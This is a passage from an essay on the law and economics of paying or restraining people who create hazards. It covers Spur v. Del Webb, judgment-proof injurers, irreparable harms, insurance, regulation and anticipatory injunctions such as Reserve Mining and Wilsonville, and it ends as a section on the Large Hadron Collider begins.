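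Finally, the neighbours decide whether stopping the smoke is worth the price. Suppose the smoke does $500 of harm to each of 1,000 neighbours. Together they lose $500,000, so they should pay the $300,000, or $300 each. If the smoke did only $200 of harm to each, they would lose $200,000 and should not pay. As with ordinary damages, the court needs to know only one side's loss.

### The feedlot and the retirement town

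The leading case is *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.*, which the Supreme Court of Arizona decided in 1972. Collins's *Indemnification of a Nuisance Defendant for Costs* describes how the dispute arose. In 1956 Spur's predecessor chose a site for a cattle feedlot in farming country 15 miles west of Phoenix. By 1959 there were about 25 feedlots and dairies within seven miles. That year the developer Del Webb bought 20,000 acres nearby to build Sun City, a retirement town. It paid about $750 an acre, when land on the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000.

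Both businesses then grew towards each other. Spur bought the feedlot in 1960 and expanded it from 35 to 114 acres, with room for 20,000 to 30,000 cattle. Webb extended Sun City southwards until only 500 feet separated the houses from the feedlot. The smell and flies made it hard to sell the nearest plots.

Local press clippings kept with the News-Sun's *Court picks defendants* (1973) show that Webb first tried to buy Spur's land. The negotiations failed, and Webb sued for an injunction in 1967. In 1970 the trial judge found that the feedlot was a public nuisance and ordered Spur to clear it in three stages. Spur's lawyer said moving might cost the company nearly $2 million. Spur left the site in 1971, and in 1972 the Supreme Court upheld the injunction but ordered Webb to pay for the move.

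The court said it could have refused to help Webb if Webb had been the only victim, because Webb had built beside an existing feedlot. But the residents were suffering too, and the court wanted to protect them. It did not blame Spur, which had no reason in 1956 to expect a new city next door. If Spur had opened its feedlot on the edge of a growing city, it would have had to pay for its own move.

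Krier and Schwab question whether this was really rule 4. Under that rule, Webb could have seen how much it would have to pay and chosen to put up with the smell instead. The court instead ordered Spur to move and Webb to pay for it, so nobody had to show that the move was worth its cost.

Giving Webb the choice would have caused a different problem, because it cared mainly about the plots it had not yet sold. Suppose that moving the feedlot cost $2 million, and that the smell cost Webb $1 million in sales and caused the residents discomfort equivalent to $3 million. Webb would have refused to pay for the move, although it would have been worth twice its cost.

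About 145 residents had also sued Spur for damages. In 1973 the court decided by four votes to one that Webb must join Spur as a defendant and pay part of any award, since Webb had encouraged people to move there. The News-Sun complained that victims should decide whom to sue.

The remedy remained rare. Twenty years later, Reynolds noted in *Of Time and Feedlots* that lawyers often described Spur as the only case of its kind. The Arizona court had limited its ruling to the facts before it. Reynolds expected other courts to use the remedy only if the nuisance seriously disturbed the public and the plaintiff had arguably moved towards it.

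### Why pay the person who creates the danger?

One reason to pay a hazardous actor to stop is that he was there first. If Webb could have made Spur leave at Spur's expense, Webb would have had little reason to look for a site without feedlots. Reynolds argues that making the developer pay encourages it to think about such conflicts before it builds. Webb could probably afford to pay, since its 20,000 acres cost about $25 million less than they would have at Phoenix prices, though much of that difference must have reflected the distance from the city.

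Collins reports the common objection that protecting whoever arrives first would let someone start a foul-smelling business in empty country and burden the surrounding land forever. Buyers would pay less for that land. A compensated injunction reduces this problem because a growing town can still remove a pig farm. But the town must pay to do so, and the price of the land will reflect that expense.

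A second reason is that one polluter's loss may be easier to measure than the losses of thousands of victims. Calabresi and Melamed pointed out that finding all the victims, telling them their rights and bringing them to court can be prohibitively expensive. Reynolds thought Spur's moving costs were easier to estimate than the value of living without cement dust. Easier measurement helps only if the court does not also have to divide the bill among the neighbours according to how much each benefits.

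Even Spur's loss was hard to determine. Collins notes that the court wrote in one place that Webb owed a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or closing, and in another that the trial court should assess the damage resulting from the injunction, which could be larger. Spur had also tested a chemical spray meant to neutralise the smell. The system cost $4,000 to install and $12,000 a year to run, and Spur planned to double it. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the doubled system would have cost about $488,000 in total, a quarter of what Spur's lawyer said the company might lose by moving. If the spray worked, Spur's true loss was much smaller than the lawyer claimed. But the evidence that it worked came from Spur's own managers, and the spray was not designed to stop the flies.

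The third reason is distribution. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a factory that burns cheap coal and pollutes a wealthy part of town. Its workers earn little, and most of its customers are poor. An injunction or damages might hurt the workers by making the factory close or cut production. If the factory may pollute freely, the wealthy homeowners may never join together to pay for cleaner coal. Under rule 4, the homeowners can force the factory to use cleaner coal but must pay the extra cost, so the air improves and the workers keep their jobs.

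This example depends on the factory staying open. If the order closes it, the payment goes to the owner, and the workers still lose their wages unless the court counts the wages as part of the loss.

### Nozick's principle of compensation

Nozick thought society sometimes owes compensation to the people it stops, but he based this view on a different kind of case. Suppose the law forbids a man with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure and hit somebody. He may never have hurt anyone, and without a car he may struggle to work or see his friends. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that the people the ban makes safer must compensate him for the disadvantage.

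The principle covers someone who is forbidden, because he is unusually dangerous, to do something that most people do and that matters in their lives. It does not cover someone who enjoys playing Russian roulette on strangers. Nozick also meant to exclude a manufacturer with an unusually dangerous process, so a factory or feedlot owner would probably receive nothing.

The amount of compensation also differs. Under rule 4 the polluter recovers his loss, but Nozick required only enough to remove the disadvantage compared with other people's normal situation. Suppose the man would have spent $2,000 a year on a car and now needs $3,000 a year for taxis that serve him equally well. On Nozick's view he is owed $1,000 a year, even if he loved driving and would have paid far more to continue.

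### Free-riding by the people who should pay

Krier and Schwab found it paradoxical that rule 4, a liability rule meant to replace group bargains, requires a large group to agree on whether to pay. Suppose 401 of the 1,000 neighbours in the earlier example pretend that the smoke does not bother them. The other 599 would pay at most $500 each, or $299,500 in total, which is $500 short of the $300,000 needed. The smoke would continue, although stopping it would produce a net gain of $200,000.

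Sun City's residents had similar difficulty paying for their lawsuits. In December 1967, the president of the homeowners' association said that more than $100 million of property was at stake and that the suits would benefit the whole community. The fund for experts and other expenses held nearly $3,000. The campaign was still at an early stage, but people who gave nothing would have enjoyed the same clean air as those who contributed.

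A class action gives the group a single representative, but Krier and Schwab doubted that a lawyer would know what clean air was worth to each client or would put the clients' interests before the fee. They proposed letting the polluter choose instead, under a rule they called the "double reverse twist". The court estimates the neighbours' harm and offers him that amount to stop, and the neighbours must pay it if he accepts. If the harm is $500,000 and a filter costs $300,000, he installs the filter and keeps the extra $200,000. The rule avoids a group decision, but it still requires a compulsory levy, and it pays the polluter more if his activity is more harmful.

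### When a buyout makes a hazard worth starting

Payments to stop can encourage people to create hazards. Suppose an explosives store would cost $1 million to build and would earn $800,000 over its life, after running costs. It would cause its neighbours $3 million in expected harm. Nobody would build it for the business alone, since the owner would lose $200,000.

Now suppose he expects a 60 percent chance that the state will close the store as soon as it opens and pay for its lost earnings. Officials cannot tell how much the store would really earn, and he can persuade them that it would have earned $1.5 million. His expected receipts are 0.6 × $1.5 million + 0.4 × $800,000, or $1.22 million. He now expects a profit of $220,000, so he builds the store. He would build it if the chance of a buyout were anything above about 29 percent.

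The result depends on how the state calculates the payment. The table shows the owner's expected profit for this store and for one that would really earn $1.2 million. Each building costs $1 million and is worthless after the store closes.

| What the owner receives on closure | Store that would earn $800,000 | Store that would earn $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| **No closure is expected** | −$200,000 | $200,000 |
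| **Claimed earnings of $1.5 million** | $220,000 | $380,000 |
| **The neighbours' harm, $3 million** | $1,120,000 | $1,280,000 |
| **True lost earnings** | −$200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Building costs only** | −$80,000 | $80,000 |
| **Nothing** | −$680,000 | −$520,000 |

Paying the owner's true lost earnings does not make the first store profitable, but paying inflated claims, or basing payments on the harm he threatens to do, could. Even accurate payments let him ignore the risk of closure, so he still has a reason to build the second store, although the state will probably close it and the money spent on building will be wasted.

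Nozick considered a neighbour who announces that he will put up an ugly structure on his own land. If the neighbour really wants the structure, paying him to give it up is a genuine exchange. But he may have drawn up the plan only to sell his promise not to build, since making a threat can cost less than building. In that case, the buyer is no better off than if the neighbour had never existed. Nozick thought people could properly prohibit that sort of exchange, but the neighbour's motives may be impossible to prove.

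### Limiting the reward

If the state pays only the owner's sunk costs (money he has spent and cannot recover), he makes no profit from a buyout. This would discourage the first store but not the second, because the state would be insuring the owner against closure. He might also spend too much on buildings if he expected the state to reimburse him.

A cut-off date is stronger. The state compensates people who invested before it and gives nothing to those who start or expand later. Neither store is then worth starting if the owner expects a 60 percent chance of closure. The date must not leave time for a rush, since announcing that payments will end next year would encourage people to build this year.

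The Arizona court's reasoning works like a cut-off date because it protected Spur only from a change that Spur could not have foreseen. Under a stricter cut-off that treated Webb's purchase in 1959 as notice, Spur would have been compensated only for its original 35 acres, not for the 79 acres it added later. A fair date depends on what each side could have known. Webb's lawyer argued that his client could not have predicted Spur's expansion, and Spur's side replied that it had not known that Webb would build so far south.

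Some legislatures have written similar limits into statutes that protect established businesses from nuisance suits. Reynolds cites an Indiana law that protected a farm or factory after a year of operation if the neighbourhood then changed. The protection did not apply if the owner had significantly changed the type of operation or its hours, or if the farm or factory would have been a nuisance when it began operating.

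### Governments that paid

Governments can avoid some free-riding by funding the payments through taxes. Germany's coal phase-out law of 2020 set 2038 as the latest date for ending coal power. The government agreed to pay the owners of lignite (brown coal) plants €4.35 billion, of which €2.6 billion was for RWE and up to €1.75 billion for LEAG. In 2022 RWE agreed to stop generating power from lignite by 2030 without additional compensation.

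In 2021 the European Commission opened an investigation, partly out of concern that the companies' claims were inflated. The claims counted profits far in the future, which the plants might never have earned if coal was going to become unprofitable anyway. The Commission approved RWE's payment in December 2023. Under terms announced in 2024, LEAG would receive €1.2 billion for social costs and restoring land, plus up to €550 million depending on whether its plants would otherwise have kept running profitably. For hard coal, Germany used auctions in which owners competed to accept the smallest payment. The first, in 2020, closed about 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for €317 million.

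The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, has a fund that pays developing countries the extra cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. Richer countries contribute according to an agreed scale, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. The fund does not pay to convert factory capacity installed after 25 July 1995. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. This is not due to the fund alone, because the treaty also imposed binding limits and restricted trade with countries outside it.

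Paying polluters too much to stop can give them a reason to pollute more. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they produced while making a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, so owners had a reason to produce more of it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

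In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park if other countries and donors contributed $3.6 billion, roughly half of the expected revenue. By 2013 Ecuador had received only about $13 million, and Correa abandoned the offer. Production began in 2016. In a 2023 referendum, about 59 percent of voters chose to stop it without any payment from abroad. The government closed the first well in August 2024 and said closing the rest would take until 2029.

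### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

The economist Bård Harstad proposed in *Buy Coal!* (2012) that countries worried about climate change buy fossil fuel deposits abroad and leave them unused. If these countries only burn less coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If they only mine less, the price rises and other countries mine more.

Harstad's solution was to buy the deposits that are barely worth mining. Suppose coal sells for $60 a ton and one deposit costs $58 a ton to mine. Its owner gives up only $2 a ton by leaving it unmined. If burning the coal would do $40 of damage per ton to the buyers, both sides can gain from a sale. Once the buyers own enough of these deposits, a small rise in the price no longer brings new foreign mines into production. The buyers can then reduce their own mining without others replacing it.

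Nobody can create a coal seam to sell, so the incentive to start a hazard is weaker than for the explosives store. A high price could still encourage companies to search for more deposits.

*The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2016) later identified another difficulty. An owner who expects to sell soon leaves her forest or oil field untouched while she waits. But the buyer then has no reason to pay yet, because he is already getting what he wants. If he keeps delaying, she may stop expecting an offer and start cutting or drilling.

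## Where damages fail: harm beyond payment

The factory example favoured damages on the assumption that the owner could pay for any harm he did, that money would make up the neighbours' losses, that everyone knew whose smoke had caused them, and that a court would still exist to make the award. For some risks, at least one of these assumptions is false.

Damages are supposed to compensate the victim and to deter the injurer. They can fail at one and still succeed at the other.

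| What goes wrong | Compensation | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| **The injurer cannot pay** | Falls short, unless the victim has her own insurance | Fails if he expects to lose less than prevention would cost him |
| **Money cannot restore the victim** | Fails | Can still work if the injurer has to pay enough |
| **Nobody can prove who caused the harm** | Fails for victims who cannot prove their case | Fails if the injurer expects to escape liability |
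| **No claimant or court survives** | Fails | Fails |

### An injurer with too little to lose

An injurer is judgment-proof if his assets and insurance are too small to pay the damages a court would award. Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such an injurer treats any liability above his assets as if it were equal to them. An uninsured person with $30,000 loses no more by causing $100,000 of harm than by causing $30,000. His victim may have insurance that covers the remaining $70,000, but her policy gives him no reason to be more careful.

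In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem from the "disappearing defendant" problem, in which the defendant never comes to court. Raising the award, as in the factory example, can make up for defendants who escape suit but not for those who cannot pay.

The judgment-proof problem affects both whether people start dangerous activities and how carefully they carry them out. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, because it can lose only $100 million. Once it has built the plant, it may also spend too little on safety.

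A variation on the factory example shows how much this can cost society. Suppose each owner has only $100 and his smoke will do $10,000 of harm. As before, prevention is equally likely to cost any amount from $0 to $200. Even if the court awards the full $10,000, he can pay only $100, so he prevents the harm only if that costs less than $100. Half of the owners do so, which again adds $25 to the average cost per factory. The other half do $10,000 of harm each, which adds $5,000 and brings the average to $5,025. If the state bans the smoke and every owner obeys, the average cost is $100.

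For any harm H of at least $100, the cost under damages is 25 + H/2. This exceeds the $100 cost of a ban once H is greater than $150. More generally, if the owner has assets A, below both $200 and the harm, damages cost:

A²/400 + H(1 − A/200)

The first term is the average spending on prevention and the second is the remaining harm. A ban is better if this total exceeds 100, so that H(1 − A/200) > 100 − A²/400. The right-hand side equals 100(1 − A/200)(1 + A/200). Dividing both sides by (1 − A/200) gives:

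H > 100 + A/2

An owner with $200 who could pay only 2 percent of the damages would still prevent the harm if prevention cost less than $200. To be deterred, he only needs to have more to lose than prevention would cost, even if that is too little to compensate his victims.

This is much harder to achieve when the harm is unlikely. Suppose the smoke has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is still $10,000, but an owner with $100 now expects to lose only $1. Only 1 owner in 200 prevents the harm, and the average cost to society rises to about $9,950. An owner would need $20,000 for the threat of damages to make him prevent the harm in every case.

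A negligence rule can deter some people whom strict liability does not. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example of an accident that causes harm of 100. Its probability is 15 percent if the injurer takes no care, 10 percent with moderate care at a cost of 3, and 8 percent with high care at a cost of 6. Moderate care is best because the cost of care and the expected harm total 13, compared with 15 for no care and 14 for high care.

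Now suppose the injurer has only 50. Under strict liability, he expects to lose 7.5 if he takes no care and 8 if he takes moderate care (3 for the care and 5 in expected damages), so he takes none. Under negligence, moderate care frees him from liability, so he pays 3 to avoid an expected loss of 7.5. He will take moderate care if he has more than 20, whereas under strict liability he does so only if he has more than 60. As before, though, the court must judge how careful he was, and he may still engage in the activity too often.

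### Losses that money cannot replace

A person who loses an ordinary car can buy another with the damages. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, calls such losses replaceable. Damages cannot buy a substitute for a family photo album or the use of one's legs. Death is the extreme case, because the victim cannot receive the money.

According to *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* (Keating 2003), American damages for death leave out the value of the victim's life to her. Relatives can recover what she could have claimed had she lived, including for pain she felt before she died. They can also claim for their own financial losses and, in many states, for the loss of the relationship. Keating concludes that an injurer can take the most important part of a life's value to the victim "for free", so the law puts too little pressure on him where the harm is worst.

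Shavell points out that courts tend to base awards for death on lost earnings, which makes the awards low for children and old people. Suppose a factory exposes 10,000 people to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and each would accept $1,000 to bear it. One death is expected, and the group would accept $10 million in total. If the court would award $1.5 million for the death, the owner will not spend $5 million to remove the risk, even though removing it is worth $10 million to the people exposed.

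The $10 million is the sum of what many people would each accept for a small risk, not a price at which any of them would agree to die. A person's price may rise faster than the risk does, as with the man who might lose his leg. Someone certain to die can't spend the money herself, though she might value leaving it to her family. Many people would refuse any amount, so damages for their deaths can't approximate a price at which they would have agreed to die, as damages for a car approximate a price at which its owner might have sold it.

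The case for treating death as a non-compensable harm rests on the premise that nothing paid afterwards can compensate the person who died. Some economists would say this matters less because people accept money for small risks of death, so it may be possible to compensate them beforehand. Shavell adds that the death of a child causes terrible grief but usually creates no need for money, so a parent has little reason to buy insurance against it. On this view, an award that covers only the family's financial loss may be the right amount of insurance, though it deters too little.

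The state can close that gap by adding a fine to the damages. In the example, the family would receive $1.5 million and the state would collect another $8.5 million. The owner would then expect to pay $10 million for the death, so he would spend the $5 million on prevention if he had enough money for the threat to matter. Arlen also thought that the existing rules for death and physical injury were generally not optimal, which is a reason to change the awards but not necessarily to abandon damages.

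### Precaution beyond what balancing requires

Keating argued that better damages awards would not be enough, because some injuries call for more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would justify. He defended two standards found in American safety statutes. The safety standard requires the removal of every "significant" risk of devastating injury. The feasibility standard requires the same, except where removing the risk would cripple the activity.

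In Shavell's example of the three levels of care, balancing costs and benefits requires only moderate care, because high care costs 3 more and prevents only 2 of expected harm. If the harm were a death and the injurer could afford high care without crippling his business, the feasibility standard would require it as long as the remaining risk was significant. The two standards may disagree partly because the example's figure of 100 for the harm undervalues a death. If the true harm were above 150, high care would pass the balancing test too. But Keating would require high care even if 100 were the right figure.

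Keating's main examples are workplace poisons and carcinogens. Inhaling cotton dust can cause brown lung disease, which permanently damages breathing. An estimated 100,000 current and retired American cotton workers had the disease, about 35,000 in its most serious form. He stresses that such injuries are severe and irreparable, and that giving up the activity would avoid them. The activities are also so large and long-lasting that some workers are certain to be hurt, although how many and which ones is uncertain.

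Keating thinks that maximising net benefit may be sensible when one person weighs a risk against her own gain, but not when some people lose their lives or health so that others can have cheaper cloth. He argues that fairness requires treating people in ways that could be justified to them, so the urgency of each person's interest matters, and not just how much people would pay to protect it.

The main objection is that the money might save more lives elsewhere. If dust controls cost $50 million per life saved and road barriers cost $2 million, spending $50 million on barriers would save 25 lives instead of one. Keating accepts that his standards sacrifice some overall welfare. He also cites the philosopher Annette Baier's reply that there is almost always a more efficient way to save lives, so this reasoning could justify letting people die again and again.

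The objection is strongest when a government is dividing a fixed safety budget. It is weaker against a mill owner, who, if he spends less on dust controls, will probably not put the savings into road barriers. Very strict standards can also lead to too little regulation overall, a point Keating attributes to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

### Harm without a provable cause

Damages can fail even when the injurer is rich and the loss is easy to measure. Suppose 100 people in a town would get a certain cancer each year anyway, and pollution from a factory causes 25 more cases. Doctors cannot tell which patients fell ill because of the pollution, so there is a 20 percent chance that it caused any particular case. Shavell explains that courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if he is more likely than not to have caused the harm. The owner therefore pays nothing, and the threat of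 damages gives him no reason to reduce the pollution.

If the pollution caused 150 cases a year instead, the probability would be 60 percent. The owner would then pay for all 250 cases, including 100 he did not cause. Under strict liability, this could make him spend too much on prevention or close a factory that was worth running.

Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. In the first example, the owner would pay 20 percent of the loss in each of 125 cases, which equals the full loss in 25 cases. Shavell shows why this gives him the right incentive. Let p be the probability that the defendant causes an accident, c the probability that something else does, and h the harm. The chance that an accident happens is c + p, assuming both causes never operate together, and he then pays the fraction p/(c + p) of the harm. His expected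 payment is:

(c + p) × p/(c + p) × h = ph

The polluter pays exactly as much as the harm he should expect to cause, but much of the compensation goes to the wrong people. The 25 patients whom the pollution made ill recover only a fifth of their losses, while 100 others receive money for an illness he did not cause.

The court also has to know the probabilities. If several companies sell the same drug, the court may use their market shares instead. But if one company's version is safer, its market share overstates the harm it does, so its liability doesn't fall enough to reflect the improvement.

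### Nobody left to sue

A disaster can destroy the people and institutions that damages depend on. Claims for a death belong largely to surviving relatives, so an accident that kills whole families leaves fewer people who can sue. If a state collapses, victims may survive but have no court that can help them. If everyone dies, no one can sue and no court remains, so the injurer's expected liability is zero whatever sum the law prescribes.

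A person running a project that could kill everyone has some reason to be careful, because he would die too. Suppose the project has a 1 in a million chance of killing 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million. The expected harm is $80 billion, but if he thinks only of his own life, he will count $10 of it.

### Whether these failures call for a veto

None of this shows that the people at risk need a veto. In the example of owners who had only $100, the ban did better because it made everyone prevent the harm. A regulation that required prevention would achieve the same result without requiring the neighbours' permission. The law can also make injurers bear the cost of a risk without forbidding it.

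**Compulsory insurance** makes the insurer's money available to pay the damages an injurer owes. The state has to compel people to buy it because those who couldn't pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys cover for $100,000 of liability, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses he would not otherwise have borne. Shavell found that if people had full cover at a price that reflected the expected harm, strict liability would lead them to take up a risky activity only if it was worthwhile.

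Whether an insured party is careful depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell imagined a utility with a net worth of $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If extra inspections cost $300,000 a year and reduced the annual chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.3 percentage points, they would prevent $3 million of expected harm a year. An uninsured utility would pay for them, because they would reduce its own expected loss by $600,000. A fully insured utility would not, unless the insurer could see the inspections and lower its premium. Without that, compulsory insurance would compensate the victims but make accidents more likely.

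The state could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell thought this excluded too many people. If a chemical plant could do millions of dollars of harm but its expected harm is $100,000, a $2 million requirement would exclude an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. The state could also hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which helps if the parent has money and can control the subsidiary.

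**A charge on risk** makes the injurer pay the expected harm in advance. In another of Shavell's examples, pollution has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. A company with $100,000 could pay only a tenth of the damages, but it could pay a charge equal to the expected harm of $10,000. The charge still works if nobody can trace the harm to the company or if no victim survives to sue.

The probability is hard to estimate. If officials put the chance that a project will kill everyone at 1 in a million, the charge would be $80 billion, which would stop nearly any project. If they put it at 1 in a billion, the charge would be $80 million. Records of past accidents can help them choose between such estimates for chemical leaks, but not for a disaster that has never happened.

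**Safety regulation** avoids putting a price on the risk by requiring particular precautions. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability:

1. Whether the state or private parties know more about the risk.
2. Whether injurers could pay for the harm.
3. Whether they might escape a lawsuit.
4. How much each system costs to run.

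Differences in knowledge usually favour liability, because an owner tends to know more about his factory than officials do. But the state may know more about an invisible carcinogen than the people who inhale it. An injurer's inability to pay and chance of escaping suit both favour regulation. Shavell concluded that liability should mainly govern ordinary accidents, while the state should directly restrict serious hazards to health and the environment.

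The fourth consideration often favours liability when accidents are rare. Under a negligence rule, courts examine an injurer's conduct only if harm occurs, while regulators normally check it regardless (Shavell 2012). If each of 1,000 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, courts will investigate about one accident in ten years, while annual inspections would require 10,000 visits over the same period. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* likewise treats very low probability as a reason to prefer liability, but an injurer's inability to pay as a reason to prefer regulation. A rare catastrophe has both features. Saving on inspections is then a poor reason to rely on liability, because a court would investigate only after a loss that the owner could not pay for.

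Like a negligence rule, regulation may let a careful owner operate too many plants, because he pays nothing for the risk that remains. A charge on that risk could correct this.

The choice among these rules depends partly on what the state is able to find out.

| Rule | What the state must know |
|---|---|
| **Strict liability** | How much harm occurred and who caused it |
| **Compulsory insurance** | How much cover is enough, and whether insurers can observe care |
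| **Charge on risk** | How likely the harm is and how large it would be |
| **Safety regulation** | Which precautions are worth their cost, and whether people take them |
| **Ban** | Whether the activity is worth its risk, and whether anyone is still doing it |
| **Veto for those at risk** | Who is at risk and whether they have agreed |

A veto requires no official estimate of what a life or a precaution is worth. It also works against an actor with little money, because he must obtain consent before he starts. These are strong reasons to give a veto to the only neighbour of an explosives store. The case is much weaker for a rescue helicopter that flies over a city. Its flights could kill somebody on the ground, and no payment would compensate that person. But if every resident had a veto, a single refusal would stop flights that save many more people than they endanger. Regulation could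 instead require good maintenance and safer routes.

A ban or a veto can also fail against a judgment-proof actor if the only penalty for ignoring it is a fine. The owner with $100 would obey only if prevention cost him less than $100, so the average cost to society would again be $5,025. Prison might deter him even though he has little money to lose. Otherwise, officials have to close his factory before it does harm.

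## Injunctions against harm that has not yet happened

Damages are awarded only after the harm, so they do not restrain an owner who has little to lose. A court can instead grant an anticipatory injunction, which forbids an activity before it has caused the feared harm. The judge must then rely on a prediction, whereas in *Boomer* dust had already been falling on the neighbours for years.

### What a claimant must show

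In an American federal court, a claimant first needs standing, which is a personal stake in the dispute. She must face an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct would cause and that a court order could prevent. Someone who lives beside a planned explosives store probably has standing, but someone in another state who merely disapproves of it does not.

A lawsuit can take years, so a plaintiff trying to prevent harm will usually ask for a preliminary injunction first. Brooks explains in an essay on preliminary remedies that the judge must consider how likely she is to win, the irreparable harm she would face without the order, the balance of hardships between the two sides, and the public interest. If she wins at trial, the judge applies the similar *eBay* test to decide whether to grant a permanent injunction.

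In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. Read strictly, this rules out an injunction against any unlikely disaster, such as the oil spill in the pipeline case. If the claimant is instead entitled not to be exposed to the risk, the requirement is met, because the activity is certain to infringe that entitlement. But everyday activities such as cooking also expose others to some risk, so the judge still has to decide which risks are serious enough to stop.

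### Reserve Mining and Wilsonville

The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and washed about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior. The federal government sued in 1972, and three states joined it. At first the case was about water pollution, but in 1973 the plaintiffs argued that the company was also releasing fibres much like asbestos into the air of Silver Bay and the drinking water of Duluth. People who inhale asbestos at work get cancer more often, but nobody could show that Reserve's fibres had made anyone ill. After 139 days of trial, the judge ordered the company to stop the discharges immediately, which meant closing the plant.

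The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, changed the order in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). It could not find that harm was more likely than not. The claim that the water was dangerous rested on a theory that swallowed fibres explained the extra stomach and bowel cancers among asbestos workers. The evidence about the air was stronger, because inhaling asbestos dust was known to be associated with later illness. The court reasoned that when proof is unavailable, a judge must weigh the probability of harm together with its consequences. It decided that a reasonable medical concern about cancer was enough to require Reserve to remove the fibres.

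The risk was not enough to justify closing the plant at once. Reserve had invested more than $350 million and employed 3,367 people in 1970. It had long resisted moving its waste onto land, but during the appeal it offered to spend $243 million to do so and to filter its air emissions. The court gave Reserve a reasonable time to convert the plant or close it, and told it to reduce the dust in the air sooner. The workers' union had argued that long unemployment might damage families' health more surely than the lake water would, and the judges saw some merit in this argument.

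Reserve kept dumping waste into the lake until 1980, when it began using a site inland. At 67,000 tons a day, it would have dumped about 120 million tons over those five years.

The Eighth Circuit could act on a mere concern partly because a federal statute allowed courts to stop water pollution that was "endangering" health, and the court read that word to include potential harm. The village of Wilsonville, Illinois, relied on nuisance law. SCA Services had opened a landfill there in 1977 for toxic waste, including PCBs (industrial chemicals that may cause cancer), cyanide, mercury and arsenic. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine, where about half of the original coal remained in pillars that held up the ground.

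A mining engineer testified that the ground would sink and crack, letting the chemicals into the groundwater. He had poured green dye into a crack on a nearby farm and watched it come out in a trench 10 feet away within 25 minutes. A biochemist predicted that chemicals might mix and explode or catch fire, but could not say when or through what exact reaction. The company's experts disagreed with both men.

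In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a landfill and dig up the waste and contaminated soil. It accepted that a judge should stop an activity in advance only if a nuisance is "highly probable", and found that the evidence met this test. The company's state permits did not protect it from the order, because officials had issued them based on inaccurate data from the company. The trial judge had considered the need for such sites and the money already spent, but gave more weight to residents who had lived there long before the landfill opened. Dust, smells and spills were already bothering the village, so the case was not only about future harm.

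The risk from Reserve's fibres would probably not have met the Illinois test. The test's weakness is that it ignores how bad the harm would be. Suppose one landfill has an 80 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm, and another has a 5 percent chance of doing $1 billion. The expected harm is $800,000 from the first and $50 million from the second, but a judge applying the test could stop only the first. Justice Ryan, who agreed with the result in *Wilsonville*, wanted a sliding scale that required less probability for more severe harm. That is close to the approach in *Reserve Mining* and, unlike the Illinois test, could allow an injunction to prevent an unlikely catastrophe.

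### What P means in Posner's formula

A judge asked for a preliminary injunction must also allow for the possibility that the claimant will lose at trial. The legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed minimising the irreparable harm that either side can expect to suffer in violation of its legal rights. Richard Posner, by then a judge, turned this into a formula, which Brooks describes as the dominant academic view. The court should grant the injunction if:

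P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win the case after a full hearing. Hp is the irreparable harm she will suffer if the court refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer if the court grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it.

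P is the plaintiffs' chance of winning at trial, which is easy to confuse with the chance of disaster. The chance of disaster belongs in Hp, the plaintiffs' expected harm if the judge refuses the injunction. Suppose neighbours sue the owner of a new explosives store and have a 60 percent chance of winning. If the store opens before the trial ends, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that would do $500 million of harm, so Hp is $500,000. Waiting for the trial would cost the owner $600,000. P times Hp is $300,000, and (1 − P) times the owner's loss is $240,000, so the judge should grant the injunction. A judge who used 1 in 1,000 as P and $500 million as Hp would compare $500,000 with $599,400 and refuse it.

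The two probabilities can be very different. A claimant who can prove that the owner lacks a required permit may be almost certain to win, even though an explosion is very unlikely. But the probabilities are connected if her legal claim depends on the danger. Under the *Wilsonville* test, P is the chance that the trial court will find a nuisance highly probable, so weak evidence of danger lowers both P and Hp.

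Brooks rejects the formula. He argues that legislators have already weighed the competing harms when they write a law, so a judge who weighs them again is replacing the law with her own policy. He compares the formula's multiplication to diagnosing obesity by multiplying a patient's waist size by his body mass index. Either number might be useful alone, but nobody has explained what their product measures. His objection applies where a judge could not weigh the harms even after a full trial, so it has less force in nuisance cases such as *Wilsonville*, where the final decision involves weighing them.

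### The collider cases

The Large Hadron Collider accelerates protons around a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva and smashes them together. CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research, built it to study the basic constituents of matter. Some critics feared that a collision could create a tiny black hole that would slowly consume the Earth. Almost every physicist who considered the question thought the machine was safe.

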